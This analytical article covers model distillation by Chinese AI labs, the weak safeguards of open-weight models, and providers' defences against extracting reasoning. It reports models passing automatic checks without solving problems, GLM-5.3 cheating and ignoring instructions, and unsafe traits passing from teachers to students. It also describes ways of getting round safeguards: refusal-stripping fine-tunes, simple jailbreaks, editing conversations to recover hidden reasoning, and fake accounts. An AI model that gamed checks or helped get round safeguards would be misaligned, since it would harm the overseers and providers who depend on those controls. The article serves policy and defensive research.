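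Under Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's base model used about 5.5 trillion in its main pre-training. It seems very unlikely that Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen on anything like that much Claude text, so either the average exchange was much shorter or most of the text served some other purpose.

At the other end, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and he is probably right, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own. The number of tokens matters less than whether the student already has the skill. Six Qwen and Llama models that had not yet learned to reason at length improved greatly with 4.3 billion tokens of R1 data, which isn't much more than DeepSeek's total, and s1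 improved a great deal with only 1,000 traces.

### Starting a skill and finishing it

People who build models disagree with the agencies mainly on this point. Lambert says developers use a closed model's outputs mostly in SFT or mid-training, to get a new ability started. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect physics problems, buy a closed model's worked solutions and fine-tune on them. The developer would then go through what he describes as a long and strenuous process of generating more data, filtering it and applying reinforcement learning.

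Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, takes a similar view on his blog. He thinks that distilled data gives a model an efficient "cold start", and that the large jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Text from another model is harmful at that stage, because the model being trained is meant to learn from its own attempts.

The arithmetic of RLVR shows why a start can be valuable. A group of attempts teaches the model nothing if they all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

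1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When p is 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, so nearly every problem is wasted. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises p to 5%, the chance becomes 56%, and 35 times as many problems are useful for training. The model can then improve without the teacher.

A developer without a teacher model can still sample many attempts, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would need about 1,000 attempts per correct solution, compared with 20 at 5%. Millidge says this works, though it wastes computing power, and R1-Zero had already shown that a strong base model can learn to reason without anyone's traces. In his experience, getting the first few correct solutions is rarely the bottleneck. Developers struggle more with building enough varied environments, with automatic checks that make mistakes, and with models that learn to pass those checks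 without solving the problem.

Some commentators, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, believe that Chinese developers also use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning. In his later post, a response to Thompson, Lambert argues that using Fable 5 this way would cost too much and that its grades would be too messy to give a large gain. Anthropic did report that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but the February numbers were so small that Lambert thought DeepSeek was experimenting. DeepSeek's July traffic was about 80 times as large, though much of it may have been customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on.

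Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. He and Millidge have some stake in this, since Lambert builds open models and Millidge says Zyphra distils too. But they know the work firsthand, and their account fits the published recipes for R1 and Olmo 3.

The best evidence that copying mattered may be how hard the accused companies worked for access, since companies don't usually go to this much trouble for data that hardly helps. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba ran more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and made nearly three million requests on its busiest day.

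Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, suggests that Chinese laboratories turned to distillation because they lacked good suppliers of training data. Its author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026 and found no equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, the companies that pay experts to write training examples for OpenAI and Anthropic. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and found their quality poor. On this account, distillation was the quickest way to fill the gap, and losing it would be a temporary setback while China built its own data industry. Millidge likewise says that American laboratories distill from human experts, whom they pay billions of dollars, while Chinese laboratories distill from existing models, which is much cheaper.

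One part of this explanation now looks wrong. Interconnected expected the shortage to affect independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, while laboratories inside large firms could draw on the firm's own data. At the time, Anthropic had not accused any laboratory inside a large firm. Soon afterwards it accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all, and in September it also accused Xiaomi. Evidently, firms with plenty of customers and data still want Claude's answers.

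In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit from doing so. But she said distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and that the size of its role isn't clear from public information. Anthropic's September counts have since shown much more traffic than she knew about, though they don't measure its effect.

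### A several-fold saving against a tenfold gap

Another way to approach the question is to ask how much computing power distillation replaces. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks what could let companies with a tenfold disadvantage stay close, and finds distillation the most convincing candidate. Its evidence is patchy, as it readily admits:

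- Qwen models trained on R1's outputs matched the science scores of models with several times their pre-training compute. In mathematics the saving was a hundredfold or more.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers changed other things too, so distillation can't claim more than a part of this.
- GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. On tests of factual recall, small distilled models often do worse.

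Epoch guesses from this evidence, without much confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

It is possible to get a rough idea of what that means in months. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best closed models, counting both more chips and better methods, grows by a factor g each year. A developer with G times less compute, whose methods save a factor s, then trails by

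12 · log(G/s) / log(g) months

With G = 10 and g = 10, a developer that saves no compute through distillation is 12 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3, the lag shrinks to about 6 months, and with a factor of 5 it is under 4. Most measured lags in 2026 were between four and seven months. So if Epoch's guess is right, distillation could cut the one-year lag expected from having a tenth of the compute by about half.

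That would be a large contribution, but the calculation assumes a growth rate, and a slower one would lengthen every lag. The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes, since better algorithms that save the same factor would have the same effect.

Epoch's examples may also overstate how much a company gains from training on someone else's closed model. Qwen's teacher was R1, which shows its reasoning in full, and OpenAI could train GPT-5-mini with full access to GPT-5. Claude and GPT hide most of their reasoning, and Lambert thinks their outputs would be very hard to train on without it. This is presumably why the accused companies tried so hard to extract the reasoning. Alibaba reportedly added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning first.

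### Research, rented chips and open teachers

Chinese companies also do original research, such as DeepSeek's work on GRPO and on an attention design that needs much less memory. Epoch doubts that this gives companies with little compute an edge, because richer ones can run more experiments and pay for more talent. It estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the largest advances, such as reasoning models, came from OpenAI or Google.

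A lab that follows others gains a lot from knowing that an approach works. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, some with much less compute. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that. Some of the reduction may have come from training on OpenAI's outputs, but a competent team could also have achieved it using the public knowledge that long reasoning improves results.

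Ideas also leak through security breaches. Toner describes an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably usable for training. A single sentence about a training method can be more useful than a great many sampled answers, and counting API requests would not reveal that it had leaked.

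Progress also depended on access to chips. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia processors in other countries for years, so they have more computing power than imports into China would suggest. Moonshot in particular relies on overseas providers. Without them, it could hardly have pre-trained K3, whatever data it had for the later stages. Distilling a model provides examples of its behaviour, but a company still needs computing power to train a capable model of its own.

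Developers also distill from open models, which further complicates any estimate of how much they gained from closed ones. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its open model Inkling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. The OpenThoughts team likewise got its best results with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. As open models improve, developers have less need to break providers' terms by training on closed models' outputs.

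It may be hard to say where such a skill came from. If K2.5 learned some of its behaviour from Claude, a model trained on K2.5's outputs could pick it up without any direct use of Claude. Some people call this "distillation washing". Lambert thinks the accusation is weaker now that open models are such good teachers in their own right, and that they may be easier to learn from.

By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's capability index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 after R1's release in January 2025. The gap had widened to about 9 by November 2025, but SCSP's later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3 puts it at 5. Most of the catching up therefore happened more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts, though the gap also shrank in 2026 while the reported traffic grew.

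The early catching up is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because earlier distillation campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the web was already full of ChatGPT's answers. American companies were also spending far more by 2025, so without distillation the gap might have grown even wider that year. Distillation could explain the narrowing in 2026, but so could a better architecture, which Moonshot credits for K3. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

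### Autumn 2026 as a test

The cleanest test would be to cut off distillation, change nothing else and see how much Chinese developers slow down. Something like this happened in autumn 2026, but the United States restricted the developers' computing power at nearly the same time.

OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Then, on 19 November, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters via The Business Times, 26 November).

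Anonymous sources told Reuters that both measures were hurting. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027. Another said the defences had slowed Moonshot too, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

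The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models' lag behind Western ones could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if tighter defences hold them back further. The article doesn't show how it arrived at nine months. Hugging Face's estimate from the same month was still two to five months.

The article also cites the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. On 1 September the best open model had been only three points behind. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, and some of the new ones suit Chinese models less well. GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the old version in June, so K3.1 Pro's 47 mostly reflects the new scale. Anthropic had also released a stronger model, which widens the gap even if Chinese developers keep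 improving at the same pace.

The timing helps a little to separate the two measures. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Since those suppliers didn't yet have to follow the rule, it can't easily explain GLM-5.5's delay in November, which makes the source's remark about distillation defences more plausible. But companies may have reacted early. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia around the time the rule came in. Large training runs are also often delayed for ordinary technical reasons.

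Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation should first slow the smaller updates between flagships, because those depend mostly on post-training. He said limits on computing should affect the flagships, which need large pre-training runs. So far the pattern of releases looks more like a shortage of computing. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, on 23 November, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro that month, while the flagship GLM-5.5 is late. But this interpretation conflicts with what the Reuters source said about GLM-5.5, and three releases are very few to judge by.

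The companies get their chips from different sources, which could make 2027 more informative. Paul Triolo, an industry consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors. If computing power is the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down the most. If closed models' outputs matter more, DeepSeek and Z.ai should slow down as well, unless they find other teachers as easily as Moonshot apparently has.

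## What happens to safeguards when weights are public?

Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards that training put into its weights, and can remove most of those. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the host's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. The most durable defence so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but researchers have shown this only on small models, and it is much better suited to biology than to hacking.

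### Safeguards in the weights and around them

The developer of a closed service trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and the host runs software that scans prompts and answers, keeps logs and lets staff ban accounts. If a user persuades the model to comply, the scans may still catch the exchange. A user who gets past both may leave a suspicious pattern in the logs, which is how Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns.

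The only safeguards that come with downloaded weights are the refusals trained into the model, and cheap further fine-tuning can remove them. Companies that host open-weight models can add filters, but people who run a model on their own machines don't have to. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts, and said that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

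Attackers may not need to change GLM-5.3's weights to get past its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the two weeks between launch and publication to test and strengthen those safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that they still got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular got similar results. The official release refused none of the tasks in Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

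Even the 64% figure would offer little protection. If attempts were independent, three tries would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.64)³ ≈ 95%

A host might notice the failures and close the account, but nobody is watching a private server.

### Leaving the dangerous subject out

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning it in the first place. They used Llama 3.3 70B to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of documents passed immediately. The researchers used a small classifier to choose which of the rest to remove, though in the strictest version they deleted them all. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and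 a half on 80 GPUs.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model never saw the options together, and compared how probable it found each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge.

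O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which a company might do innocently, did not restore the knowledge.

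The attack's 300 million tokens amount to less than 1% of the roughly 47 billion that the strict filter removed, assuming the deleted documents were of average length, although much of what the filter removed was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, because WMDP's data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

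Filtering training data also has limits that better filters wouldn't fix. A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone puts a relevant passage in its prompt, so a search tool undoes part of the protection. This matters less when the passage is easy to find, because a person could have read it without the model. While filtering can remove knowledge, it doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge from almost any training text.

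The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised test scores instead of lowering them. All the models were weak for their size and had no instruction tuning, so the experiments can't show whether a large reasoning model would work out what was missing from its training data.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason for caution about safeguards that remove only some of the training data on a subject. OpenAI cut several biology data sets roughly in half before pre-training the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full data sets, and found no loss of biological skill.

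Hacking is an even harder case because a model that writes and debugs software well already has much of what an attacker needs, and a developer can hardly filter programming out of a model it sells to programmers. Z.ai says in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers start with a model that already has the knowledge and try to make it hard to recover. Circuit Breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, works on a model's activations. Let h₀ be the list of activations that a text produced before the training and h the list it produces afterwards. On harmless text, the method keeps h close to h₀. On harmful text, it pushes h towards

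h · h₀ = 0

which means that the two lists point in unrelated directions. Later layers then can't find the information where they learned to look for it. Latent adversarial training adds an opponent. At each step, software alters the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns not to produce it even then.

A 2024 method called TAR builds simulated fine-tuning attacks into training. In simplified form, it minimises

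L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

where θ is the model's parameters, A(θ) is the model after an attack, and λ sets the balance. The second term rewards parameters that leave the model bad at the harmful task even after someone has tried to retrain it. The simulation is expensive, and a real attacker can train for longer, or differently, than the simulated one.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking.

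Circuit Breaking stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering did not. Models with both defences did best overall. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages. For now, a publisher can make misuse slower and more expensive, but can't count on preventing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Attackers can retrain a model, so tests of the released version may understate the danger. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues, who reported this work, assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

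The fine-tuned model mostly scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and lost on the other three. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek-R1 model with web browsing. It hardly improved in cybersecurity, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already do, and went ahead with it.

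The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models too. But the study may also understate the danger, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try further pre-training on the biology data they had filtered out.

A result like this also goes out of date. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss used its time and tools poorly and stopped too early, general weaknesses that extra training on hacking puzzles couldn't fix. Later models have fewer of these problems. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai reports that post-training alone more than doubled the scores on exploitation tests. Further training that added little in 2025 could therefore add more now. Anyone can also apply next year's training methods to weights published this year, so the worst-case risk from a model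 can increase after its release.

Another problem, Wallace and colleagues note, is that they mainly compared gpt-oss with models already available. If each new open model raises the best existing score by three points, no single release looks like a big step, but ten releases raise it by 30 points. They therefore advise publishers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

### What does a student inherit from its teacher?

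Anthropic has argued that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is certainly true of the filters and monitoring around Claude, which a developer cannot copy by sampling the model's outputs. A student can learn refusals, however, if they are in its training data. The ChatGPT copies of 2023 did, and became less toxic than their base models. But a developer who buys answers about programming and physics gets few refusals and has every reason to discard them.

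*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers some support for Anthropic's claim. In its experiment, teacher models had a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. The teachers followed the rule almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of it. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities, which closed services mostly withhold, inherited much more. Behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests, is easy to lose.

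Even deliberately training a model to copy refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, paired with a closed model's refusals, and safety got worse. Developers can still pass on safeguards if they take some care. *SafeSteer* (2026) had better results with on-policy distillation. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the students became safer without becoming as overcautious.

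Student models may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how another copy of the same model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to prefer cats too.

Some simple algebra suggests why this might depend on a shared base. Suppose both models start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount t. On any set of prompts, its outputs change by roughly Jt, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One step of training the student to match those outputs moves it by

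s = η · JᵀJt

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

s · t = η · |Jt|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. This can drag along a fondness for cats. If the student starts from a different base, the calculation no longer applies.

The experiments mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen through number sequences in either direction. For example, a Qwen model trained on number sequences from an OLMo model that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

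Numbers may be an unusually poor way to carry a trait, though. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect disappears when all of the student's parameters are trained, in which case large developers might never see it, but the question is still open.

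More worrying traits than a love of cats can spread too:

- In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of unsafe agents behaved unsafely more often even though the researchers had filtered the training data. The increase was 34.3 percentage points in one setting and 20.0 in another, but it varied a lot between training runs.
- *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher instructed to be evil that wrote data on unrelated subjects. As the student saw more of it, the share of its answers that an AI judge considered unsafe rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. It began its replies to harmful requests with a refusal about as often as before, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed the change.
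- *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of two teachers, one willing to accept harm to people and one not. Both teachers gave correct answers to ordinary exam questions, with no mention of safety. After training on such answers, the first teacher's student would accept a risk to people to meet an operational goal, and the second's chose the safer option.

Cautious habits, like reckless ones, can evidently pass to another model through ordinary answers, which counts somewhat against Anthropic's claim. A model trained on Claude's answers might pick up some of Claude's caution even if none of those answers are refusals. But the developers Anthropic accuses start from their own base models, where hidden transfer is less reliable, and then apply a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic is probably right about most of these models, mainly because their developers choose what to keep.

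### GLM-5.3 in tests

In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

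In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. GLM-5.3 was further behind in Irregular's results. It completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the most Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test.

Part of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws comes from memory. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, it often reconstructed the original code from its training. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, although in some of them the model had already found the flaw. In other tests, it did this even when the instructions forbade it. Memory helps less with private software, so these scores may overstate what the model could do to a company's own systems. Closed models also rely on memory in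 this way, so comparing GLM-5.3 with them is fairer than judging it by its raw scores.

The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones. The Decoder notes, for instance, that AISI's tests had no defenders.

### CrowdStrike's report on a DeepSeek model

Evidence from real attacks addresses that objection, but it is messier. In *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes a hacking group linked to China that ran DeepSeek and another commercial model through ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's defences. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defence companies.

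The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the attackers probably got into about 140 of them, though CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine. A person can type up to 40 commands an hour, according to a CrowdStrike executive, while this system could exceed 1,500. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. A human operator still chose targets and gave instructions.

These findings come from one company, CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) points out that neither the company nor the press cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The coverage also leaves unclear whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for an API. If it used an API, the attack shows what a capable, cheap model with weak oversight can do, but the publication of the weights contributed little to it.

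### How much do open weights add?

Attackers also use closed models. CrowdStrike examined four other groups active between May and August and found that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report. They often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. One group broke into at least 15 organisations in an operation aimed at Argentine health care. Anthropic's filters and monitoring didn't stop everyone, and a closed model may still be the better tool for a skilled group.

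An attacker who gets past the safeguards on a downloaded model can keep using that copy, because no later fix reaches it. By contrast, when a company discovers an attack on its own service, it can ban the account, fix the filter and study the logs, and the attacker has to start again. AISI says open weights pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though it also wants governments to weigh that risk against the benefits of privacy, lower cost and control over one's own software.

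The extra risk also depends on who is attacking. Vapor Panda had been breaking into governments since 2021, years before CrowdStrike saw it use AI in this way, so the models mainly gave it speed and scale. A less skilled group might gain more, since two of the four groups in the earlier report showed little technical skill and still compromised several targets. There is much less evidence in biology. The tests of gpt-oss and the filtered models measured knowledge and troubleshooting on paper, but not whether a novice with a model could do the laboratory work.

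Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have some time to do so because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months later, and anyone who downloaded it could exploit any of those flaws that were still unpatched.

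## Can developers stop others training on their models' outputs?

Companies that sell access to closed models can make unauthorised distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had cut the reasoning data that distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. A model's final answers are much harder to protect than its reasoning, because customers pay for the answers and can usually do without the reasoning.

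When a programmer sends a closed model faulty code and gets a corrected version back, the request and the correction already form a training example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Any change that made the correction less useful for training, such as a missing step or a deliberate mistake, would probably make it less useful to the programmer too.

### Terms of use

OpenAI's service agreement bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic's terms also prohibit unauthorised distillation. In 2022 and 2023, academics and open developers in the United States worried a lot about such clauses. Lambert recalls in his February post on Interconnects that the worry died down later in 2024, and that no company had taken action against a smaller developer.

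Companies mostly enforce the terms by closing accounts. The accusations against Chinese laboratories concern breaches of service agreements, and nobody has proved them in court. The terms are also hard to enforce against someone who never agreed to them. The Vicuna team, for example, trained on ChatGPT conversations that other people had posted online.

### Protecting the reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially useful for training, so companies hide them. Google at first showed users Gemini's traces, and the developers of s1 trained their model on them. Google soon hid the traces, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation.

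OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much a teacher model's reasoning traces help its students. OpenAI started from one pre-trained model and trained some students on the exact traces and others only on what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests after supervised fine-tuning. They kept an advantage after reinforcement learning when they could use more computation per answer. Hiding traces therefore seems worthwhile, although the other students may also have learned a lot.

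Anthropic sends API customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they return with each new message so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. Users could previously get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this, drops the block.

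On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for banned distillers to continue their collected conversations from a new account. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its stronger models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards. The check on edited conversations applies to everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 and three other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

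OpenAI tested its own protections with automated attackers. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 2 attempts per success at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%, and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. But a real attacker would repeat whichever method worked best, so the average may overstate the protection.

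### Finding distillers among ordinary customers

Developers can rarely identify a distiller from a single request. In its February post, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many honest customers might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send requests in sync.

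Resellers make this harder by spreading requests across large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most. It also shares technical evidence with cloud providers and other laboratories, as OpenAI does.

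OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. On 30 September, it reported disrupting a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

Both companies also use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and outside teams attack its two classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses those teams found. The classifiers catch some indirect requests, such as one asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic doesn't necessarily run them on its less advanced models.

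### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave a first estimate of these measures' combined effect. Distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and the safeguards had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic compared the safeguards' robustness with that of its protections against helping people build biological weapons. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting.

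The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic also turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, so that repeated attempts cost money.

Anthropic took these measurements on its own platform and describes the evidence as early. It can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who learned to avoid detection would look like one who had stopped. Anthropic also admits it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new system, and doesn't know how long the defences will keep working.

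Even a hundredfold reduction in exchanges can leave enough to train on. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. One per cent of that is 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models. The comparison is rough because many exchanges may not have yielded a usable trace, but s1 improved greatly with only 1,000 traces.

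### Making outputs teach less

A company could instead show its model's reasoning but alter it so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes doing this while the model writes. If p(y) is the probability the teacher gives to token y, the service samples from

p̃(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T) · exp(λ·Δ(y))

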